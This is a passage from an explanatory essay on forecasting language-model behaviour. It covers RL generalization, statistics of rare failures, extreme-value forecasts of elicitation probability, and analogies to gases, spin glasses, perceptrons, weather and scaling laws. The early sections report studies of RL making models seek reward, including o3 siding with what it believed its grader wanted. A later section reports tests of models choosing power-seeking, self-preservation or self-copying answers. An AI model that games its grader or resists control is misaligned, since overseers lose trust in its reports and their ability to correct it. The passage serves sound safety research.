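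With a single environment, both strategies get the full benefit of training, so the trick stays a hundred times as common as the general strategy and ends up in 99% of answers. With ten environments and the same total training, each trick gets only a tenth of the benefit, so its odds rise by a factor of e^1.2, or 3.3. The general strategy still gets the full benefit and ends up in 94% of answers, while each trick appears in 0.2% of answers in its own environment. Using varied environments therefore suppresses the individual tricks but spreads one strategy to every task, where it can shift all the answers together.

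*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own mathematical toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to become dominant. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the conditions where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line, so one could extrapolate it, at least in the toy model.

Apollo Research reports that it checked the decomposition on real RL runs with language models. This supports its account of why traits become more or less common, but a forecast also requires knowing how common a strategy is at the start and how much reward it will earn. Evidence on whether RL makes models seek reward at all is mixed. An earlier study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in an RL run sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. *Does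 RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. Both studies compared models from before, during or after RL. A direct test of the prediction would need to compare more varied training with less varied training, which neither study did.

### Rare behaviours

For some behaviours, the average hardly matters because a single failure can do serious harm. For example, a model might give one person working instructions for making a nerve agent, even if it refuses everyone else. In such cases, the developer wants to know whether a failure will happen at all.

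If each query independently has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The table applies this to 10 million queries, and adds the chance that a test with 100,000 queries would reveal nothing.

| Failure rate | Expected failures in 10 million queries | Chance of at least one | Chance that a test of 100,000 finds none |
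|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | Nearly 100% | 37% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 99.995% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 99.9% |

A test of 100,000 queries would therefore usually miss a failure that is almost certain to occur in use. Even if the test finds no failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 100,000. An error that small makes the test an excellent measure of the average, but over 10 million queries it could mean anything from no failures to about 300.

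These figures also assume that queries are independent. If someone finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and posts it online, thousands of people may repeat it, and failures will come in bursts.

### Forecasting the worst case

Testers can learn more from a test than whether anything went wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a model's answers to the same query vary. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 is more dangerous than one it refuses every time, although a single attempt at each would probably look the same.

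Their method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in a test set.
2. Convert each one into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high against the score.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to shares too small to appear in the test.

If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, the straight line means that

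−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. This is a power law, like those for loss, but in the number of queries to one finished model.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −ln Q, where Q is the threshold probability, falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The method assumes that it falls by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

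| Number of queries, n | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability that one query in n reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

If the testers had asked for only one answer to each query, they would have had about a 99% chance of seeing no failure. Yet the forecast is that a million queries would include one that produces a failure about once in every 18 attempts.

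The straight line has a basis in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many values. For a broad range of underlying distributions, the average of many independent values tends towards a normal distribution, and the largest value tends towards one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the line is straight. This regularity does not come from individual deviations cancelling out, as it does in an average.

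The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pretrained models behind them. For most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information.

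The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. A few misses were much larger, so the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The researchers also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, which in effect extrapolates from typical queries to the worst one. This method had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores.

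The gap was wider when they forecast how many queries would exceed an elicitation probability that at most a few test queries had reached. Ordinary queries were of little use for predicting these exceptional ones. The tail method's forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average. The bell curve's were off by a factor of 2,000 with 100 test queries and 11,000 with 1,000, though the forecasts from the larger tests were also for rarer events.

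Jones and colleagues also studied power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up a model for a particular use) and asked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. In cases where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, the errors were 14 points for their method and 18 for the bell curve. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it can act.

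The method relies on two assumptions: that the ten highest scores are already part of the tail, and that the tail continues in the same way. With only ten points, the fitted line can change a lot from one test set to another. The largest deployment in the experiments was at most a thousand times the size of the test, but a popular model may receive billions of queries a day. Test queries must also come from the same distribution as real ones, and attackers can break this assumption by switching approaches when one fails.

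The forecasts also apply only to an existing model. Further training can change the elicitation probabilities of all the queries at once, as it does in emergent misalignment, and the developer would then have to measure the tail again.

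## Do the comparisons with gases and with weather and climate hold?

To explain why loss is easy to forecast, people often compare it to the pressure of a gas or to the climate, and compare a single ability to one molecule or one day's weather. Both comparisons are partly right. Independent variations among molecules cancel in a large average, and the climate can follow outside conditions even when nobody can forecast the details. But neither comparison explains why a curve fitted to small models holds for large ones, or why small models often give no sign of an ability that a larger one will have.

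### The pressure of a gas

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. Each moves at several hundred metres per second and hits others billions of times a second, so nobody can predict where it will be a moment later. But pressure, the combined push of all the molecules that strike the walls, hardly varies.

Counting the molecules in the left half of the container shows why. If each of N molecules has an independent 50% chance of being there, the count has a mean of N/2 and a standard deviation of √N/2, so it typically varies by 1/√N of its mean. That is 10% for 100 molecules, 0.1% for a million, and about six parts in a trillion for a litre of air. Fluctuations in pressure shrink in the same way.

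Steadiness alone would not tell anyone what the pressure will be after the gas heats up. For that, physicists use an equation of state, a formula that links the large-scale properties of a substance. The simplest is

pV = NkT

where p is the pressure, V the volume, T the absolute temperature and k a constant that is the same for every gas. The factor 1/√N corresponds to the cancelling of noise in the loss, and the equation of state corresponds to the scaling law.

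Gases also show that a simple law can break down even when there is almost no noise. At ordinary atmospheric pressure, steam shrinks by about a fifth as it cools from 200 °C to 100 °C, much as the formula predicts. It then condenses into water, which takes up about a 1,600th of the space. Measurements of the volume of hotter steam alone would give little warning of this change.

### Self-averaging

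The molecules of a pure gas are all alike, but many materials contain fixed irregularities, such as impurities, that differ from one piece to the next. Physicists then want to know whether one large piece is representative of all the others. For a property X of samples of size N, they look at the relative variance

R_X(N) = Var(X) / [X]²

where [X] is the mean of X over many samples. X is self-averaging if R_X(N) tends to zero as N grows.

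*Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems* (Wiseman and Domany, 1995) gives the usual argument for expecting this, and credits it to Brout. If we divide a large sample into n blocks, each much wider than the distance over which parts of the material influence one another, the blocks are nearly independent, so the variance of their average is proportional to 1/n. This is the variance formula for averages with a correlation of zero.

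The same material can have some properties that self-average and others that don't. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes self-averaging as a property of an observable, not of the whole system. The best-known example is the spin glass, a material in which each atom acts as a tiny magnet. Random interactions make some pairs of atoms tend to point the same way and others in opposite directions. No arrangement lets every pair line up as its interaction favours, and one sample can settle into many different arrangements.

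In the standard theory of a spin glass where every atom interacts with every other, the energy self-averages, as *Spin Glasses* explains. The distribution of overlaps, which measure how similar two arrangements of the same sample are, does not self-average in this theory. *Ordering and Broken Symmetry in Short-Ranged Spin Glasses* describes how it keeps differing from sample to sample, however large the samples are. But if only nearby atoms interact, the overlap distribution must self-average, according to *Metastates and Replica Symmetry Breaking* (2022).

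Language models show a loosely similar contrast. In the *PolyPythias* runs, accuracy was usually stable from run to run, but individual answers differed.

One could test whether a language model's loss self-averages by training several seeds at each of many model sizes and checking whether the variance between seeds, relative to the reducible loss, keeps falling as models grow. Porian and colleagues' small models fit this pattern. On one dataset, the variation between seeds fell from about 1% of the reducible loss to about 0.2% as the loss itself fell, assuming an irreducible loss of about 1.8 nats. Nobody seems to have measured whether this continues in large models.

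### Learning as a problem in physics

Physicists have applied these ideas to neural networks since the 1980s. *Neural Networks* (Horner and Kühn, 1996) describes the approach for the perceptron, the simplest network. A perceptron multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. In the usual set-up, a "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels random inputs, and a "student" perceptron is trained on P of these examples. The student's generalization error is the probability that its output differs from the teacher's on a new input.

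This error depends only on how well the two sets of weights match. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the teacher's weights and w₁, w₂ and so on the student's, both scaled so that their squares average 1, then

R = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_N w_N) / N

generalization error = arccos(R) / π

A student with R = 0.9 gets about 14% of new inputs wrong. The training examples correspond to the impurities, since each random set produces a slightly different student. But R is an average over all N weights, so in a large perceptron nearly every training set gives almost the same R and the same error. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997) reports simulations that tested this and found that the variance of the generalization error vanishes as N grows.

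The error of a large perceptron depends on a few quantities, such as α = P/N, the number of examples per weight. Horner and Kühn compare this result to the equations of state of gases. For perceptrons that classify all their training examples correctly, the typical error is about 0.62/α when α is large, so ten examples per weight give an error of about 6%. The theory provides both the exponent and the constant of this power law, so neither had to be fitted to data.

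The comparison with a gas works very well for a perceptron. Physicists call a quantity like R an order parameter, and Aubin (2020) notes in *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* that a few order parameters typically describe a large system correctly. Nobody has found a small set of order parameters that determines the loss of a language model.

### How a language model differs from a gas

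Horner and Kühn's calculation assumes that training reaches equilibrium. If the noise in training has a suitable form and training lasts long enough, the probability of each set of weights depends only on its training error, not on the details of the training method. But Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that the noise from training on random batches is stronger in some directions than others and changes with the parameters and the data, so there may be no equilibrium of this kind. In a simple teacher-student model, *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) links good performance on new data to the failure of two properties that hold in equilibrium.

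Noise can still cancel without equilibrium, but the lack of equilibrium makes it harder to derive a law for the loss and limits what we can learn from the theory about single abilities. An equilibrium theory describes where training ends up, not how long it takes. Horner and Kühn give the example of a perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1. If there are fewer than about 0.83 random examples per weight, some setting of the weights classifies them all correctly. But as the perceptron grows, no algorithm with a practical running time is likely to find such a setting, however few examples per weight there are.

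A second difference is that the molecules of a gas all count equally, whereas some skills affect far more tokens than others. If a skill's weight is proportional to 1/rank, the average of a million skills varies as much as the average of only 126 equally weighted ones. It then typically varies 9% as much as a single skill does, instead of the 0.1% that the gas formula would give. Developers also care which skills a model has, whereas physicists don't need to know what a particular molecule is doing. Finally, the forecasts of induction heads by Aoyama and colleagues show that single items can sometimes be forecast, which the gas comparison wrongly suggests is hopeless.

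The laws also have different origins. Physicists can derive pV = NkT from the mechanics of moving molecules, and k is the same for every gas. Developers fit the exponents of a scaling law to their own training runs, and usually have to refit them when the data or training method changes. Some researchers now derive exponents from measurable properties of text, but their theories cover only part of the scaling law. In November 2026, Huang and Deng still described the mechanism behind scaling laws as under active investigation.

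### Transitions that averaging doesn't smooth

Averaging can fail even when all the parts are alike, if they start to change together. In an ordinary magnet, neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Heating weakens this tendency, and at a critical temperature the material as a whole stops being magnetic. Atoms influence one another only over short distances when the material is far from that temperature, but as it gets close, patches of aligned atoms grow until they are as wide as the sample.

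Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, explains why averaging fails in this case. A sample of width L in d dimensions contains about (L/ℓ)^d independent regions, where ℓ is the distance over which its parts are correlated. If ℓ is 4 atoms, a flat sheet of 256 by 256 atoms has about 4,096 independent regions, and its average typically varies by about 1.6% as much as a single region does. If ℓ is 64 atoms, the sheet has only 16 regions, and its average varies by 25% as much. At the critical point there may be just one region, and a larger sheet doesn't help because the regions grow with it.

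Wiseman and Domany simulated sheets of up to this size in which the links between neighbouring atoms were randomly strong or weak. Far from the critical temperature, all four properties they examined self-averaged. At the critical temperature, the magnetization and the susceptibility (how strongly the material responds to a magnetic field) did not. The relative variance of the energy still shrank, but more slowly than usual, so a sheet's energy could be predictable even when its magnetization was not.

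Martin proposes that neural networks learn best at the boundary where self-averaging begins to fail, and that they overfit beyond it. His example is a small network trained on images of handwritten digits for far longer than usual. Its accuracy on new images rose until about a million steps, then dropped as unusual patterns appeared in its weights. It is unclear whether this applies to the pretraining of language models. Their loss differs little between random seeds, so there is no sign there that it has stopped self-averaging.

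A collective transition can also change an average abruptly without making it noisy. The perceptron with weights of +1 and −1 is again a good example. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* considers a version with very noisy training, which many examples compensate for. The outcome then depends on a single number g, the number of examples per weight divided by the noise level. A large student settles at the overlap R that minimizes

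g × arccos(R)/π − s(R)

s(R) = −[(1 + R)/2] ln[(1 + R)/2] − [(1 − R)/2] ln[(1 − R)/2]

The first term is the penalty for errors. The second is the logarithm, per weight, of the number of possible students with overlap R. There are far more mediocre students than good ones, so noise favours the mediocre ones until there is enough evidence to outweigh their number. Solving for the minimum gives:

| g | Typical error on new inputs |
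|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1.0 | 39% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| Just below 1.70 | 30% |
| Just above 1.70 | 0% |

By g = 2, the best student matches the teacher exactly, although a forecaster who had seen the errors up to g = 1.5 would probably expect an error of about 25%. (A student that starts with random weights can stay stuck at a worse solution until g reaches about 2.08.) The error is a function of an average over all the weights, but it still jumps because every weight depends on the same examples and so on all the other weights. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (Martin and Mahoney, 2017) notes that a perceptron whose weights can take any value learns smoothly, and warns against drawing broad conclusions about real networks from such simple models.

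This jump is abrupt, but chance plays little part in it. It happens at almost the same value of g in every sufficiently large perceptron of this kind, and anyone who knows the equations can calculate that value. A forecaster who instead has to extrapolate from smaller values of g will be surprised. Many forecasts of single abilities may fail for the same reason, and the usual comparison with one erratic molecule in a steady gas doesn't account for this kind of failure.

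### Why climate is easier to forecast than weather

In the August 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei said that "you can predict statistical averages of the weather" but that the weather on a particular day is very hard to predict. He compared the averages to the loss, which he said was sometimes predictable to several significant figures, and the particular day to specific abilities such as arithmetic and coding. Earlier in the interview, he said that nobody knew why loss falls so smoothly with model size and data, and he didn't offer the weather comparison as an explanation of these scaling laws.

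The meteorologist Edward Lorenz did much to explain why daily weather is hard to predict. In 1963, he described a simple model of a fluid heated from below, in which tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they change the whole outcome. According to RealClimate (2008), a blog by climate scientists, this work became famous through the title of a 1972 paper about whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

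The 1963 model is also a simple illustration of the difference between weather and climate. *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* plots its behaviour over a long period, and the path traces a shape with two lobes. A small error in the starting point soon makes it impossible to predict which lobe the system will be in at a given time. But almost any starting point produces the same two-lobed shape if the model runs for long enough.

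Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, put numbers on the growth of errors in the real atmosphere. Large computer models suggested that small errors double every two to four days. With a doubling time of three days, an error of e₀ grows after t days to about

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/3)

An error of 1 °C would grow to 8 °C after nine days, which is about as bad as guessing from typical weather for the season. Instruments ten times as accurate would add about ten days to the forecast, if nothing else went wrong. But errors in motions too small to measure, such as those inside clouds, grow within hours and soon disturb the larger patterns. Lorenz estimated that they cause errors of about one degree after a day or so, which then double just as initial errors do. He concluded that forecasts of daily weather have an absolute limit of "a few weeks". Scientists now often put the limit at about two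 weeks, which Encyclopedia.pub connects with another of his models, from 1969.

Larger and slower patterns are predictable for longer. Teaching slides from Colorado State University's *Weather vs. Climate* give these rough limits:

| Phenomenon | How far ahead it is predictable |
|---|---|
| Small eddy near the ground | 10 minutes |
| Thundercloud | 1 hour |
| Mid-latitude storm system | 3 days |
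| Large standing wave in the atmosphere | 10 days |
| El Niño | 100 days |
| Deep ocean circulation | Perhaps 50 years |

Lorenz argued that averaging over a long period is not enough to make the climate predictable, and distinguished two kinds of climate forecast. The first starts from the present state of the atmosphere and oceans and predicts how averages will develop, for example whether next winter will be colder than normal. Such a forecast can still fail, because the averages of an irregular series are themselves irregular. If it succeeds, it is usually because something that changes slowly, such as sea surface temperature, carries information from the present into the future.

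The other kind predicts how the statistics of the weather would respond to a change in outside conditions. Lorenz's example, in 1975, was a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Such a forecast doesn't depend on the order in which particular days occur. The Colorado slides compare it to aircraft design, where engineers can't predict each swirl of air around a wing but can predict the average flow well enough for planes to fly. Likewise, nobody can tell in summer whether it will snow in Fort Collins on a given day in December, but it will almost certainly be colder than in summer, because the Earth's tilt determines how much sunlight arrives.

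A forecast of loss resembles this second kind of climate forecast. Model size and the amount of data correspond to sunlight and carbon dioxide, and the forecaster doesn't need to know which token the model will learn next. The comparison also helps explain why averaging alone doesn't make a quantity predictable, since the average must still respond to outside conditions in a regular way.

### Global and regional forecasts

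Climate scientists have measured how much harder it is to forecast a part than the whole. *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) compares 21st-century temperature projections from 15 climate models, each run with three emissions scenarios. It separates the uncertainty into three sources. Internal variability is the natural fluctuation that would occur even if outside conditions stayed the same. Model uncertainty comes from models responding differently to the same conditions. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing how much greenhouse gas people will emit.

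Internal variability made up a larger share of the uncertainty in smaller regions and over shorter periods. Its share was much larger for the British Isles than for the whole world. In most regions, it accounted for 40% to 60% of the total uncertainty in average temperatures over the next decade. Further ahead, other sources of uncertainty were larger. RealClimate (2009) explains that different weather paths average out over time, while uncertainty about models and emissions grows.

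Forecasts for language models have the same three sources of uncertainty. The random seed produces internal variability, model uncertainty comes from having several curves that fit the small runs equally well, and the developer's future decisions about data and training methods correspond to the emissions scenario. For loss, as for global temperature, internal variability is small, and most of the Delphi team's error probably came from the choice of curve. For a single ability, it is larger. Averaging three seeds per budget cut the error of van Adrichem and colleagues' hinted forecasts for Delphi by about two thirds.

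The size of the expected change also affects how certain a forecast is. Hawkins and Sutton found that forecasts are often most certain, relative to the predicted warming, several decades ahead, because by then the warming is much larger than the natural fluctuations. Forecasts of loss should behave similarly over moderate distances. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, doubling Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by about 0.02 nats. If large models vary between seeds as much as Ajroldi and colleagues' small ones, chance would typically change the difference between two runs by 0.004 nats, or a fifth of the expected improvement. The improvement from the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter model on that curve is 0.2 nats, and chance would typically change it by only 2%.

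The number of things an average covers is only one influence on how predictable it is, so smaller regions are not always harder to forecast. In Hawkins and Sutton's results, the signal was clearer for Africa than for the whole world, because much of Africa is in the tropics, where temperatures fluctuate less and climate models agree more. Xie, Deser and colleagues also describe internal variability as small in the tropics and relatively large outside them in *Towards predictive understanding of regional climate change*. Similarly, Heineman and colleagues forecast the SocialIQA score more accurately than the average of all 30 tasks.

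Climate Lab Book describes how climate scientists measure internal variability by running the same model many times under the same scenario. It says that natural fluctuations limit how precise regional forecasts can be, even with better models. Training the same language model with ten different seeds likewise shows how much results vary by chance, but developers train their largest models only once, just as only one of the many possible versions of the next decade's weather will happen.

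### How an ability differs from a day's weather

Weather fluctuates around a mean, so an unusually cold day is almost no help in predicting the temperature three months later. An ability usually appears once and stays, and Baherwani and colleagues checked that this was true of the abilities they timed. The time it appears is more like the date a lake first freezes in winter, which depends on both lasting conditions and luck. The weather comparison works much better for the small ups and downs of a score between neighbouring checkpoints, because averaging smooths them as it does daily temperatures.

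A seasonal average also differs from the loss because it combines many days in one place, while the loss combines many tokens at one moment in training. The loss is more like the temperature averaged over the whole planet on a single day, and a single skill is like the temperature in one town. Hawkins and Sutton's comparison of the world with its regions is therefore more useful here than Amodei's comparison of a season with a day.

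No one has shown that chaos makes learning points hard to foresee, either. Meteorologists know the laws of the atmosphere well but can't measure its present state exactly, whereas developers know every parameter of a new model exactly but can't work out the result of training without doing it. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, they could repeat a run and get the same result. Training may also amplify tiny differences between runs, but this need not affect when abilities appear. Howe's tiny models started from completely different parameters, yet they acquired induction at similar times. The learning times of many tokens also partly repeat from seed to seed.

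Researchers could test whether chaos matters by copying a model partway through training, changing one parameter in the copy very slightly, and continuing to train both on the same data. If chaos makes it hard to predict when a model acquires new abilities, the two models should soon differ in that timing as much as two unrelated runs do. If they keep acquiring abilities at the same points in training, the difficulty must have another cause. Repeating the test with copies made at different stages of training would show how far ahead a forecaster could hope to predict.

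Even if chaos turned out to matter, it would explain only why runs of the same size differ, not why every small model lacks an ability that every large model acquires. The difference between small and large models is like a question about climate rather than weather, because it concerns how abilities respond to outside conditions.

Climate forecasts also have a firmer basis than scaling laws. Climate models build on known physics, such as the conservation of energy and the way gases absorb heat, which still applies under conditions that nobody has observed. A scaling law is a curve fitted to past runs, and no comparable law of nature requires it to continue. But climate models also include fitted formulas for processes that are too small or complex to calculate directly. Lorenz warned that such a formula can fit the data well and still do poorly outside their range. One example was a formula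 that estimated the Earth's reflectivity from its temperature. It was based only on measurements from the present warm period, so it might not hold in an ice age. Every forecast of a larger model's loss carries the same risk, because it extends a fitted curve beyond the data.

### Tipping points and new training methods

A climate can also have more than one stable state. Ice reflects more sunlight than land or water, so a frozen planet can stay frozen under the same sun that keeps an unfrozen planet warm. At equilibrium, a planet gives off as much energy as it absorbs, and the energy it gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it and has an average temperature of about 288 K, or 15 °C. If ice covered it and it absorbed only 40%, its temperature would be

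288 × (0.40 / 0.70)^(1/4) ≈ 250 K

or about −23 °C, assuming that the greenhouse effect stayed the same. That is cold enough for the ice to remain. Between two such states there is a tipping point, where a small further change in conditions pushes the climate from one to the other, and undoing that small change is not enough to bring it back.

Lorenz called a system intransitive if it has two or more possible long-term climates and chance may decide which one lasts. He called it almost intransitive if it stays in one climate for a long time and then switches to another. He mentioned the conjecture that the Earth behaves this way, alternating between ice ages and warm periods. He also noted that some very simple climate models have two steady states, but that slightly changing an uncertain constant can leave them with only one. A model's steady states may therefore reflect the choice of constants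 more than the Earth's behaviour.

A new training method can change a language model's abilities just as dramatically, but it is more like a change of emissions scenario than a tipping point in this sense. The developer chooses the method, whereas a climate tips because of its own feedbacks. The change can also be reversed, since a developer can train the next model with the old method. A scaling law applies to one training method, as a climate projection applies to one emissions scenario. Nobody can forecast a developer's next invention by studying the loss curve, just as climate scientists can't forecast emissions by studying clouds.

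Some events within training do resemble tipping. In training on noisy text, for example, the loss diverged with some seeds and not with others. Zhao and colleagues' models that learned to form questions resemble an intransitive system, because which of two rules a run ended up with depended on chance. The average score over many such runs would be easy to predict but would describe hardly any of the models.

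## When is an average hard to forecast, and what does it leave out?

A share index averages the prices of hundreds of firms, but nobody can reliably predict whether it will rise or fall tomorrow. News about interest rates or oil prices affects most firms at once, so averaging cancels out only part of their movements. Suppose an index gives 500 firms equal weight, each share typically moves by 2% a day, and any two shares have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula for correlated items, the index would typically move by 1.1% a day, compared with 0.09% if the shares were independent. Adding a million more firms would hardly change the 1.1% figure.

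Shared shocks alone would not make the index unpredictable, because people could try to forecast the shocks. The economist Paul Samuelson (2015) showed why this doesn't help much in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, first published in 1965. If a price already reflects what people expect, its next change is uncorrelated with its earlier ones. Suppose wheat will cost $6 at harvest if it rains and $10 if it doesn't, and both are equally likely. A contract to buy wheat at harvest should then cost $8 today. Tomorrow's weather report will put the chance of rain at either 75% or 25%, so the price will fall to $7 or rise to $9. The price will move, but the average of the possible changes is zero. If traders had reason to expect $9, they would buy today and push the price up.

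Samuelson also allowed for a constant average gain. An index that gains an average of 0.03% a day would gain about 7.5% in a year of 250 trading days. But with daily moves of 1.1%, the standard deviation of the yearly result would be about 17 percentage points.

Loss is easier to forecast than a stock index because ordinary training runs share little random variation and the text doesn't react to forecasts. A credible forecast that an index will rise next month makes people buy today, whereas publishing a forecast of a model's loss doesn't change the loss. But a change in how developers train or test the model can affect loss much as a shock affects the whole market.

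### What has to stay the same

A scaling law applies to one combination of training text, test text, architecture and training settings. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of text matters. They trained models with the same architecture and 417 million parameters, each on about 8 billion tokens from one of three collections: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web pages) and a version of the Pile (a mixture of many kinds of text).

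| Training text | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.89 |
| C4 | 3.29 | 4.05 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 |

The losses in each column differ by more than 0.4, about as much as the loss would change with a 333-fold increase in compute in the Delphi forecast. A developer who plans to change the text can train a new set of small models and fit a new curve, but can't tell from the old curve how far apart the two will be.

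Poor tuning is harder to notice. Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size. With 16 they could not estimate a law reliably, with 64 it was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Good settings are rarer for small models. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. Four random tries would therefore all miss that range 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% for the larger one. The smallest models would seem worse than they could be, which would make the curve too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic.

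Even well-tuned small models are a weak basis for a very long extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of runs with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Two invented curves illustrate the problem, 1.8 + 1.2 × C^−0.181 and 1.5 + 1.5 × C^−0.131, where C is compute relative to the smallest run and the first term is the irreducible loss.

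| Compute relative to the smallest run | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 10,000 | 2.03 | 1.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.90 | 1.75 |

Over the first hundredfold increase in compute, the curves never differ by more than 0.02 nats, so slightly imperfect tuning could hide the difference. At a million times the starting compute, they differ by 0.15 nats. Reaching a loss of 2.0 takes 4.5 times as much compute on the first curve as on the second.

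*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that errors in the exponent also increase the forecast's uncertainty, in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the small runs. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the forecast of the reducible loss is off by about 6% after a 300-fold extrapolation and about 14% after a millionfold one.

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose giving a range of forecasts instead of a single curve. Their algorithm divides the possible values of the formula's constants into boxes and calculates a lower limit on how badly the curves in each box fit the data. It discards boxes that cannot contain a good fit, splits the others into smaller boxes and repeats the process. The remaining boxes give a highest and a lowest forecast. The method assumes the formula is correct, so the range doesn't cover the possibility that the true curve has a different shape.

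### Smooth curves that gave different advice

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls smoothly over many orders of magnitude of compute, and concluded that developers should put most of any extra compute into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues also found smooth curves, but concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. The best model size grows as compute to the power 0.88 in the raw form of Kaplan's result, and to the power 0.5 in Hoffmann's. For a hundred times as much compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model 58 times as large trained on 1.7 times as much text, while Hoffmann's gives ten times as much of each.

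Several early large models were designed using the first rule and trained on too little text. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times as much text, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60%. Yet the corrected Chinchilla curve gives a predicted loss of 1.99 for a model with Gopher's size and amount of text, and 1.97 for one with Chinchilla's. A forecast with a 1% error could not reliably identify the better design, even though doubling the compute would lower the loss by only about as much as the difference between them. For a fixed amount of compute, loss changes slowly around the best model size, so a small error in the predicted losses can lead to a large error in the recommended size.

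In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song trace much of the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. A small model with eight layers and 512 numbers per token has about 26 million embedding parameters and 25 million others. A large model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token has about 0.4 billion embedding parameters and 64 billion others. Leaving out the embeddings halves the small model's parameter count but hardly changes the large model's, so it changes the slope of the fitted curve.

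*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* identifies three causes of the discrepancies: the computation used by the last layer, the length of the warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises), and the need to tune settings separately at each scale. Pearce and Song didn't identify the warm-up problem, and when they reproduced Kaplan's exponent they got about 0.73 instead of 0.88.

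Lourie and colleagues, by contrast, obtained reasonable laws with six ways of counting parameters. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's result, because Lourie and colleagues judged each law by how well it predicted loss, and small errors affect the estimated best model size much more than they affect predicted loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake in the third of their three methods, which disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected it and found that the method's reported confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. After the correction, the recommendations from all three methods were compatible. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that these recommendations are robust to various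 changes in the analysis.

### Groups that improve at different rates

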